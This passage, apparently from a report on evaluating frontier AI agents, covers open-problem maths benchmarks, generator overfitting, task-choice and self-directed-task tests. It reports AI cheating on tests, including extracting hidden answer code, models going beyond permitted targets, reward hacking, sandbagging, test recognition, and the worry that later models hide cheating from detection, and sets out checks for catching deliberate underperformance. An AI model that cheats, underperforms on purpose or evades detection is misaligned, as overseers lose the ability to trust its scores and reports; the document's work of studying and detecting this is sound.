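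In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain how the test checks a proof without a reference answer. The agent works without internet access and submits its Lean code. A separate program confirms that the code proves exactly the original statement, with no extra assumptions, and then rechecks every step from scratch. The agent can't pass by proving an easier statement that looks similar, or by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

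Each agent attempted each problem once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness charged Astra's usage to the budget at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by excluding a third solution that had really cost $405. But the harness had also shown Astra a remaining budget far larger than the real one, which may have affected how it planned its work. A dollar limit also makes long-term comparisons less reliable, since a price cut can raise a model's score without any change in the model.

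Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts at most of the problems, often with larger budgets. These are not benchmark scores, but they show how much the results vary:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so its official score of two wasn't luck. The other four models had only one attempt at each problem. A model with a 50% chance on each of those two problems would fail both a quarter of the time, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model can't solve them. Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. All the attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the official run.

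The set provides good evidence that an agent can solve problems of this kind, but it's a poor scale for comparing agents. Four of the five models scored zero, although they surely differ in mathematical ability. Nobody knows how hard the unsolved problems are, so a tester can't tell whether an agent that fails one came close. A few may be impossible to prove or disprove with the standard axioms. The problems also overlap, since seven concern the same kind of number set, and a proof of one of three statements about coloring the plane would settle the other two.

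Using Lean also makes scores harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to rebuild a known result that Lean's library lacked. An agent could therefore find the right argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

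Once an open problem is solved, its solution can also enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to include these solutions. For later models, Epoch AI suggests removing every problem solved before the model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

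This rule stops exact leaks but biases the comparison toward newer models. If a future model has seen all 17 solutions, the comparison will use the remaining 51 problems. Astra's official score on those is zero, because the two problems it solved are among the 17. The rule keeps only problems that the older models failed, so a new model can't score worse than they did. As with any filter based on failures, the tester should rerun the older models on the remaining problems, but the comparison will still favor the newer model.

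Another project, First Proof, instead uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so every problem is solvable and its author knows roughly how hard it is. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems, which tells us more about the systems' level than if they had all failed every problem. But 30 experts had to grade the 39 submissions by hand, and the problems are no longer secret once the organizers publish them.

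Solving an open problem doesn't prove that an agent had a new idea, because even an unsolved problem may resemble a solved one. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem might be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. That would still be a real discovery in mathematics.

### Learning the generator's pattern

When a tester publishes her task generator, developers can produce thousands of similar tasks and train on them. An experiment in *BenchEvolver*, which makes harder programming problems by altering their solutions, shows how such training can affect scores.

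Wu and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, both to write the new problems and to learn from them. They started with 880 LiveCodeBench problems from before 2025 and picked those the model solved in all five attempts. The pipeline turned 404 of these into 586 harder problems, keeping only ones the model sometimes solved. They then trained copies of the model by rewarding programs that passed the tests. Some copies trained on the 880 original problems, some on the 586 harder ones, and some on both.

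They measured the results on three problem sets that the training didn't use. The first has 80 hard problems from a later version of LiveCodeBench and the second has 96 from LiveCodeBench-Pro, all written by people. The third has 35 evolved problems that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with the same pipeline.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench, hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy | Evolved by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
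| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| Seeds | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Evolved problems | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

Training on the evolved problems raised scores on all three sets. The gains of 7.6 and 7.2 points on problems written by people are good evidence of real learning, because those problems did not come from the pipeline.

Some results also suggest that agents become familiar with the generator. Compared with training on the seeds, training on evolved problems added 2.5 and 1.0 points on the two human-written sets but 4.6 points on the set evolved by Gemini. On the Gemini set, training only on evolved problems also did slightly better than training on both evolved problems and seeds. Wu and colleagues argue that the gain can't come just from overlapping tasks or one model's patterns, since a different model wrote the test problems. They're right, but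 both models followed the same instructions for altering a solution, so an agent could still learn the patterns those instructions produce.

The evidence is too weak to say how much of the gain comes from familiarity. A difference of 4.6 points on 35 problems is less than two problems. Wu and colleagues trained only two copies on each kind of data, and their summary reports the best training stage for each kind on each test, which makes all the gains look a little larger. The evolved problems may also simply have taught harder algorithms, which are more useful on an evolved test.

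Suppose many evolved problems replace subtraction with XOR, as in the earlier example. An agent might learn how XOR works and how to recognize when an answer depends on each binary digit separately. It would then do better on any problem that involves XOR, including textbook problems. Or it might learn that problems in this style usually need a digit-by-digit method, and try that first without knowing why. That would help it on the generator's problems but not on the textbook's.

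A tester can distinguish these cases by measuring how much training improves the agent's scores on three sets of tasks that require the same algorithms: new tasks from the generator, tasks from an unrelated generator, and tasks written by people. The agent has learned the algorithms if its scores improve by similar amounts on all three sets, and has learned patterns specific to the generator if they improve only on the first. A smaller gain on the other two sets suggests some of both, provided the three sets were about equally hard for the agent before training.

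An adaptive test needs this check for as long as it runs. Each published round gives developers more examples of the patterns the generator repeats, so scores can rise steadily even if every task is new. The tester can keep a second generator private and use it rarely. If scores rise on the public generator but stay level on the private one, she should stop treating the rise as progress.

### Counting results when an agent cheats

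Keeping tasks secret doesn't stop an agent from cheating during the test. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

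METR's estimate of the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

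Suppose an agent solves three of ten long tasks fairly, fails two and cheats on five. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester leaves out those five tasks. The 30% measures how often the agent does the work as asked, but it probably understates the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of the five if it had tried to do them fairly. The 80% measures how often the agent can pass by any means. The 60% assumes that the agent would have done as well on the five tasks as on the ones it attempted fairly, which is much too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

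The 30% and 60% figures also depend on how much cheating the tester catches, because any attempt with undetected cheating counts as a success.

A better remedy is to fix the flaw and run the same tasks again. If the agent now solves two of the five, its score is 50%, and the tester no longer has to choose between assumptions. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might save some of the data. Until the rerun, she should report the score with cheating counted both ways.

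WeightBench has a similar gap. Its software checks for 28 signs of rule-breaking and scores a flagged run 0 until a person reviews it, which no one has done yet. Marasini and colleagues therefore describe all their scores as lower bounds. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, GPT-6.1 Sol leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.568 to 0.546. But the software flagged 7 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38 runs and 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 runs on the full set, so the review could easily reverse their order.

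Frontier tests may provoke more cheating than ordinary ones, because they deliberately include tasks that the agent can't solve. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The fall to zero is encouraging, but a tester can't tell from the rate of detected cheating alone whether a model cheats less or hides it better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models show much less misbehavior, METR could become more worried, because training may have taught them to avoid detection.

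### When an agent fails on purpose

Deliberate underperformance is often called sandbagging. Adaptive tests that stop getting harder after failures are especially vulnerable to it.

Suppose a test has eight difficulty levels with ten tasks each, and an agent must pass at least five tasks to move up. If an agent fails six tasks at level 4, the test ends, and the tester has no results from the 40 tasks in levels 5 to 8 that could show the estimate is wrong. In a fixed test with all 80 tasks, the same six failures would lower the score by only 7.5 percentage points, and successes at higher levels would look odd next to them.

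The changing benchmark of Lean proofs has a threshold like this. The benchmark stays the same if its best agent solves 22 of the 76 tasks (29%), but solving 23 can trigger harder tasks. The rule uses the highest score in each generation, which gives some protection because one weak result can't stop the tasks from getting harder.

Testers should rule out ordinary causes of failure before suspecting the agent. An agent with a 70% chance on each level 4 task would still fail the level by chance 4.7% of the time. Broken tasks and graders can also end a test early. Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader rejected successful work, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a computer that had no battery data.

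There is less evidence about deliberate failure. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in an evaluation, and a model that recognizes a test could in principle behave differently in one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report for a later model, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Zvi also worries about sandbagging because some of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores fell slightly. But small drops between versions are common, and a model can recognize a test without deliberately failing it.

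Several checks make a frontier estimate less dependent on the agent's early failures:

1. Repeat the level at which the agent stopped, using new tasks. The agent with a 70% chance on each task would fail twice in a row only about 0.2% of the time. This check removes bad luck, but an agent that fails on purpose could do it again.
2. Give every agent some tasks from all the higher levels, whatever its earlier results. If the agent that stopped at level 4 passes 12 of 20 harder tasks, the estimate is wrong.
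3. Look for failures on tasks that should be easy. Under the Rasch model, an agent at its frontier passes 95% of tasks that are three units easier. Four or more failures on ten such tasks would happen only about once in a thousand tests.
4. Compare the result with a held-out set that has no effect on when the test stops. Some of these tasks should come from ordinary work, where the agent has less reason to think that it is in a test.
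5. Compare the agent with earlier versions of the same model. If the new version fails tasks that the old one passes reliably, the tester should read those attempts before concluding that it is less capable.

The second and third checks catch an agent only if it underperforms inconsistently. An agent that fails every task above a chosen difficulty would look exactly like one at its limit. In that case, the most useful check is the comparison with ordinary work, which can show the agent doing something it failed to do in the test. The tester has to keep the harness, tools and time limits the same in both, because a large gap may come from different settings rather than deliberate underperformance. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings.

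## Measuring which tasks an agent chooses from a list

In the tests described so far, the tester decides what the agent attempts. At work, an agent often makes such decisions itself, such as which of five bugs to fix first or when to give up on one. Two agents that do equally well on every assigned task can still get very different amounts done if one keeps picking tasks it can't finish.

### What a choice test needs

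A choice test shows the agent a list of tasks, records which one it picks, and has it carry out that task. (An agent with no list, which has to think of its own tasks, needs a different kind of test.) To judge the choice, the tester needs:

- several options that differ in difficulty and reward
- the agent's success rate on each option, from separate trials in which she assigns the task
- a stated cost for each attempt and a stated reward for each success
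- a random order for the list
- an option to stop.

The assigned trials show whether an agent can do the hard task even if it never picks it. The tester could instead estimate success rates from a curve like METR's, which relates success to task length, but an agent may do much better or worse on one task than on others of the same length.

The order of the tasks matters because many models favor a position in the list. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks, and several strongly favored one position, whatever the task. The study randomized the order and estimated each model's bias separately. *Social Priors* (2026) ran every pair in both orders. It also let models opt out and fixed the value of opting out at zero. Without that option, a test can show that an agent ranks one task above another, but not whether it would rather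 do neither.

Suppose an agent can choose among three tasks or stop, and it pays the cost of an attempt whether or not it succeeds. A task's net value is its expected reward (the success rate times the reward) minus that cost.

| Option | Success rate | Reward | Expected reward | Net value at a cost of 1.1 | Net value at a cost of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
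| Middle task | 60% | 2 | 1.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Hard task | 20% | 5 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Stop | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 1.1, only the middle task is worth trying. At 1.3, every attempt loses money on average, so the agent should stop.

The tester can score a choice by the value it forgoes, which is the net value of the best option minus that of the chosen one. At a cost of 1.1, the middle task is best. Choosing the easy task forgoes 0.25, the hard task 0.20 and stopping 0.10. An agent that picks the middle task 70% of the time and the hard task 30% of the time forgoes an average of 0.06 per choice. This score is better than counting how often the agent picks the best option, because it gives small mistakes a smaller penalty than large ones. It also doesn't depend on luck. An agent that picks the hard task and succeeds earns 3.9 after costs, but the choice still forgoes 0.20.

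The success rates are only estimates. To be reasonably sure that the middle task has a higher expected reward than the hard one, with a gap of two standard errors, the tester would need about 500 assigned trials of each. If she raised the middle task's reward to 3, the gap would grow from 0.2 to 0.8, and about 40 trials of each would be enough. It therefore helps to measure the success rates roughly first, then set rewards that make the expected rewards clearly different.

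The same reasoning applies to stopping partway through a task. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which studies agents that pay for each tool they use, shows that one more step is worth taking if the value it adds at least covers its cost. What the agent has already spent doesn't matter, because stopping won't recover it. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and another search would raise the agent's chance of being right from 40% to 50%. The search adds 1 in expected value, so it is worth running if it costs 0.8 but not if it costs 1.2. The agent may have to look more than one step ahead, though. If an answer requires two documents, finding the first may add nothing until the agent has the second.

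*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether search agents stop at sensible points once the prompt gives them the relevant information. The information changed when the agents stopped, but not what they based the decision on. When told their budget, they stopped at the deadline. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but its decision to stop did not depend on the evidence. One model that was told the price of a search answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, and still succeeded about as often as when the harness enforced a stopping rule. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have wrongly concluded that this model had good judgment.

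### The potion game

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and language models choose freely which of six potions to brew, with no stated rewards. Four of the potions need two ingredients and two need four, added in the right order. The player picks from four ingredients and can use each only once per attempt, so a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24. The recipes never change, and after each attempt the player learns only whether it worked.

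The game has three stages:

1. **Practice.** The player attempts each potion twice, as assigned.
2. **Free choice.** In each of 144 trials, the player picks a potion and then the ingredients.
3. **Surprise test.** The player attempts each potion four more times, without feedback. The test also includes two new potions whose recipes the player could infer from the others.

The 175 people were university students who had played for an earlier study. They got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes. Five models each played a text version 50 times, with their earlier attempts in the prompt. One of them, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments.

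The table gives averages. Entropy measures how evenly a player spreads its choices, from 0 if it always picks the same potion to 1.79 if it picks all six equally often. The last row shows what a player would get by choosing and guessing at random.

| Player | Success, free choice | Success, test | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the last potion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
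| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |
| Random | 7% | 7% | 67% | 17% | 1.79 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 mostly found one easy recipe and kept making it. Their success rates then fell by 65 and 49 percentage points in the test, while people's rose. GPT-5 scored about 22%, the same as a player who knew one easy recipe and guessed at the other five would score.

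Molinaro and colleagues see signs of reward hacking here, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems too strong for this game, because the prompt describes a game about creating potions, with no instruction to learn every recipe. GPT-5 learned little, but if the aim is to fill as many flasks as possible, it played far better than people did. The test therefore doesn't show that it chose badly.

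Claude's results show why the order of the list matters. Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time on average, almost the same as people, but its individual runs were nearly all-or-nothing, and in at least half of them it picked almost only easy potions. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. The average is probably 62% because Claude kept picking the first potion, which needed two ingredients in about six of the game's ten arrangements. Its choices are therefore very little evidence of whether it prefers easy tasks. Centaur also leaned toward the start of the list and Qwen3 toward the end, while GPT-5 had no clear bias.

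Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did, and it learned nearly every recipe. A player who never repeated a failed recipe would fail an average of 5.5 times before finding a two-ingredient recipe and 11.5 times before finding a four-ingredient one. Finding all six would take 45 failures on average, leaving 99 successes in 144 trials, or 69%. Gemini's 70% is very close to this, and its 99% in the test is also consistent with this strategy.

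But Gemini didn't reproduce the variety among people. The standard deviation of its test scores was 3 points, compared with 32 for people. When Molinaro and colleagues compared the players on all their measures together, each model's runs were farther from the nearest person than people were from one another.

### How much the setup matters

In another experiment, three of the models wrote up to 100 words of reasoning before each choice. GPT-5's test score rose from 22% to 32%, but it repeated the last potion even more often, 98% of the time. Qwen3's test score doubled to 38%, and its repetition fell from 94% to 69%. Gemini learned every recipe in every run and repeated the last potion only 30% of the time, so it switched more than people did. Telling models to act like students in a psychology study had less effect, except that Gemini again switched more.

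The story around the task also affected Claude's success rate. When acrobatic moves replaced the potions and the rules stayed the same, its success rate in the free-choice stage rose from 7% to 45%, though it still repeated the last move 96% of the time. A tester who used only the potion version would have greatly underestimated Claude's ability at this kind of task, but not its tendency to repeat itself.

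The GPT-5 result is limited mainly because the model ran with minimal reasoning, and 100 words of prompted reasoning may be a poor substitute for its normal reasoning. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4 played the human version on a website with medium reasoning. It chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time and repeated the last one 84% of the time. But it often repeated recipes that had already failed, which GPT-5 rarely did, so it may have had trouble using the website. The five main models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current agents choose.

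The game also has no stated rewards or penalties and no option to stop, so the tester can't tell which choices were mistakes. In a second game from the same study, the player is told to fill as many fishing nets as possible in 300 rounds. Each net holds one kind of animal. Every round brings new offers of crab, octopus and fish, and switching to another animal empties the net. Suppose a net that holds 33 animals already contains 20 crabs. If each round now offers 2 crabs or 8 fish, finishing with crabs would take seven rounds, while starting again with fish would take five.

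People tend to stick with the first animal for too long in this game. Over 40 runs, GPT-5 stuck with it for even longer and filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with 38.6 for people. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Gemini was close to people again, with 39.0 nets, although its training data may have included the published human data. Repetition lowers the score under rules the player knows. This makes it more likely that GPT-5 and Claude repeat themselves by habit, and not just because the potion prompt gave them no reason to explore.

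### Learning progress as a reason to choose

Most people in the potion game moved on after finding a recipe, even though staying would have filled more flasks. One explanation is that people choose tasks partly by learning progress, which is how quickly their performance is improving. A learner who chooses this way will leave tasks she has mastered and tasks she can't learn, because her performance on them isn't improving. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that people use learning progress when they choose freely among learning activities.

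But performance alone can miss progress. Someone trying combinations on a lock fails every time until the lock opens, yet each failure rules out one combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, designed the potion game to test whether people track this hidden progress. For an unsolved potion, they measured it as

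LLP = 1 − (number of different recipes tried / number of possible recipes)

Despite its name, latent learning progress (LLP) falls as the player gets closer to the solution, from 1 at the start to 0 once she finds the recipe.

They then fitted models that predict the next potion from a weighted sum of factors. A potion's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its sum. The weights were about −4 for recent performance and −3 for LLP, so people tended to avoid potions they could already make and potions they had barely begun. Ignoring the model's gradual updating, we can compare three potions that each have 12 possible recipes:

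| Potion | Performance | LLP | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine recipes tried, none correct | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Not yet tried | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | −4 |

The player is about nine times as likely to pick the nearly solved potion as the untried one, and about 26 times as likely to pick it as the mastered one. Ordinary learning progress can't distinguish the nearly solved potion from the untried one, because the player has never succeeded at either.

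The version with performance and LLP best described about 63% of the participants, compared with 12% for the version with performance and ordinary learning progress. A version that also accounted for which recipes shared parts best described another 22%. This is good evidence that LLP helps explain choices in the game, but the formula needs a known number of possible solutions, which most real tasks don't have.

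The people also differed a lot from one another. Molinaro and colleagues sorted them into four groups. The 8 people in the smallest group played a little like GPT-5. They mostly kept making a few potions they already knew, and their success rate fell from 67% in the free-choice stage to 46% in the test.

An agent that ignores learning progress may still be choosing well. If each filled flask earns 1 point and nothing else counts, the agent should find one recipe and stick to it. Looking for another two-ingredient recipe would mean filling 5.5 fewer flasks on average, and looking for a four-ingredient one would mean filling 11.5 fewer. A tester who wants the agent to learn should reward it for each recipe it knows at the end. Another two-ingredient recipe is then worth finding if it earns more than 5.5 points, and a four-ingredient one if it earns more than 11.5.

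### Whether models can predict their own success

An agent has to know how likely it is to succeed to choose well under stated rewards. In the example with three tasks, an agent that estimates its chance on the hard task at 30% instead of 20% would expect a reward of 1.5 from it. It would therefore choose the hard task over the middle one, and its arithmetic would be correct.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models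 improved.

Each model then received a series of nine programming contracts. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and chose to accept or decline. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could solve half the contracts on average, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing, and perfect predictions would earn 50 cents per contract. The model saw its earlier results before each new offer.

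Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made roughly nothing. Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. For example, a model that accepts 95% of the contracts it can solve and 85% of those it can't would earn 5 cents per contract. If it accepted 65% and 35% instead, it would earn 15 cents.

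The contracts came only from tasks that either all or none of the original models had solved. This probably made the choices easier than they would be near an agent's frontier, where even someone who knows the agent well can't be sure whether it will succeed.

In a third experiment, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of SWE-bench Verified tasks. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Models that used reasoning did no better than the others. Some of this overconfidence may be due to faulty tests in the benchmark, because a model that correctly expects its program to work will look overconfident if the program fails one of them.

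Models can learn to predict their success better. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues had small open models decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. Prompting alone didn't produce reliable decisions. The researchers then compared several kinds of training, using five attempts at each question to determine whether the model could solve it.

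One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But it often picked the wrong ones, so only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. Always choosing to solve would have been correct 81.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised accuracy to 87.8%. It also left the models' ability to solve problems intact, whereas training Qwen3-4B on labels alone destroyed most of that ability.

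Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard 67% of the time. The label may be fine for deciding what a model could solve with several tries, but an agent that uses resources on each attempt needs to know its chance of success on a single attempt.

The wording of the question also affects how accurate the prediction is. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that the models' ratings of the effort a task needs and of their own ability predicted success better than their stated confidence. These ratings helped most on harder tasks. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its skill, based on a general description of the task, was a fairly unreliable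 guide to its performance, which varied widely even between tasks built from the same dataset. A tester should therefore ask about the specific task and still measure the success rate.

### Preference, competence or obedience

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. A model usually accepted a contract when its estimate was above a threshold that could depend on its profits so far. The models also behaved as if they were averse to risk.

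This caution may come from the prompt rather than from a preference. The prompt told the models to maximize profit, decline any contract they weren't confident about, and learn from earlier failures. A model that follows these instructions will look risk-averse. Each model also wrote down its estimate just before its decision, so its decisions may match its estimates partly because it stuck to a number it had just given. The experiment is good evidence that models can use their estimates when told to, but weak evidence about what they would choose without the instructions.

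An evaluation can test whether an agent responds to the stakes by changing only the payoffs. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that the decision to answer depends on the gains and losses as well as on confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) keeps the model fixed and changes the penalty for a wrong answer. In the example with three tasks, raising the cost from 1.1 to 1.3 should make the agent stop. If it picks the middle task at both costs, its good choice at 1.1 may have been an accident.

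To look for preferences, Wang and colleagues removed the rewards. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then had to do the version it chose. Half the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks were compared at the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

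Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the models may also be avoiding mistakes. A longer list gives a model more chances to sort a word wrongly, whereas a request for a metaphor has no wrong answer. More capable models should make fewer sorting errors, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but assigning models lists of each length and counting their errors would test it directly. Other results have the same ambiguity. For example, models preferred scientific and technical jobs to real estate jobs, perhaps because they do technical work better.

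The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one an estimated 14% of the time. This could be a habit from training models to please people, which removing the instructions from the prompt wouldn't undo.

Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whatever its cause. Under that definition, a tester can narrow down why an agent picks the hard task when each attempt costs 1.1:

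1. Ask the agent to estimate its chance on each task. If it says 30% for the hard one, overconfidence would explain the choice.
2. Give it the measured success rates. If it switches to the middle task, its estimates were probably the problem.
3. If it still picks the hard task, give it the net values as well. If it switches now, it probably had trouble combining the rates, rewards and costs.
4. Remove any wording that encourages ambition or caution. If the choice changes, the agent was at least partly following the prompt.
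5. Set the rewards so that all three tasks have the same net value, and vary the order and the wording. If the agent still favors the hard task, it has a preference in this sense.

The last step works only if the tester knows the success rates well. If she sets the hard task's reward based on a 20% chance of success but the agent's real chance is 25%, the hard task becomes the best choice. An agent that picks it for the reward will then look like it prefers difficult tasks.

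## Measuring the tasks an agent sets itself

When an agent chooses from a list, the tester can measure its success rate on every option and compare its choice with the best one. She can't do this when the agent invents the task. Suppose a public library gives a coding agent the code for its catalog and tells it to spend an afternoon making itself useful. The agent adds a working button that exports search results to a spreadsheet.

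The tester now has one success on a task the agent just set itself. She doesn't know how hard the task was for this agent, or whether the agent had its own idea or copied a feature that thousands of programs have. She can't calculate the value the agent gave up by choosing this task, because she can't see which others it considered, if any. The success itself means little, since an agent can succeed every time by setting itself trivial tasks.

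An agent's account of which other tasks it considered may be unreliable, because a language model can easily write a plausible list of alternatives that played no part in its decision. Models that write questions for rivals also invent their tasks, but the rules of the contest determine which questions are good. When an agent sets its own task outside such a contest, an evaluator has to judge the task's difficulty, novelty and worth after the agent has chosen it.

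### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task at all and recorded what they did. The harness runs in cycles:

1. The model receives its full history and a prompt that includes the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."
2. It reasons and calls tools. It can write, search and delete notes in a permanent memory, and it can message a human operator, who usually only replies.
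3. Its final response becomes a private note to itself, and the next cycle starts from that note.

Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. In four, it ran experiments on its own behavior. In the other seven, it developed a philosophy of its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy | Messages to the operator per run |
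|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

In one project, o3 proposed a change to algorithms that find short routes by imitating the scent trails that attract ants to a path. It added a second scent that repels them. o3 wrote out the algorithm, analyzed a version with two paths, and programmed a simulation. The harness couldn't run code, so in the last cycle o3 stepped through the program in its reasoning and listed four bugs to fix. The task looks ambitious, but neither o3 nor Szeider found out whether the algorithm works. Szeider calls the algorithm novel but doesn't report searching for earlier versions of the idea.

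In one of Gemini's experiments, the model predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes first. For the next attempt, it predicted only that the action would involve its memory and not the operator. Szeider describes this as learning from a failed experiment. The new prediction was also much easier, because it had two possible outcomes and one of them had just happened. A tester who counted successful predictions would see an improvement that came from making the prediction easier.

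The differences between models are probably real. If each run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, in the proportions 7, 4 and 7, there would be only about a 3% chance of at least three of the six models each repeating one pattern in all three runs. But Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which remove most of the randomness from their output, so a model's three runs may be close to copies of one another. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok 4 ran at 0 and followed a different pattern each time.

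The models also had some guidance, even though they were given no task. The prompt describes the model as an autonomous agent designed for continuous exploration, which exists in cycles and writes notes to itself. This description encourages a model to think about its own nature. In the Gemini run, the operator also told the model that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it.

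### Why an agent repeats a task

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agent could run code and read and write files, so it could carry out the tasks it set itself. In each run, it read any request or feedback from the user, wrote a task for itself, attempted it, and saved a summary for later runs. If the user had made no request, the agent had to come up with the task on its own.

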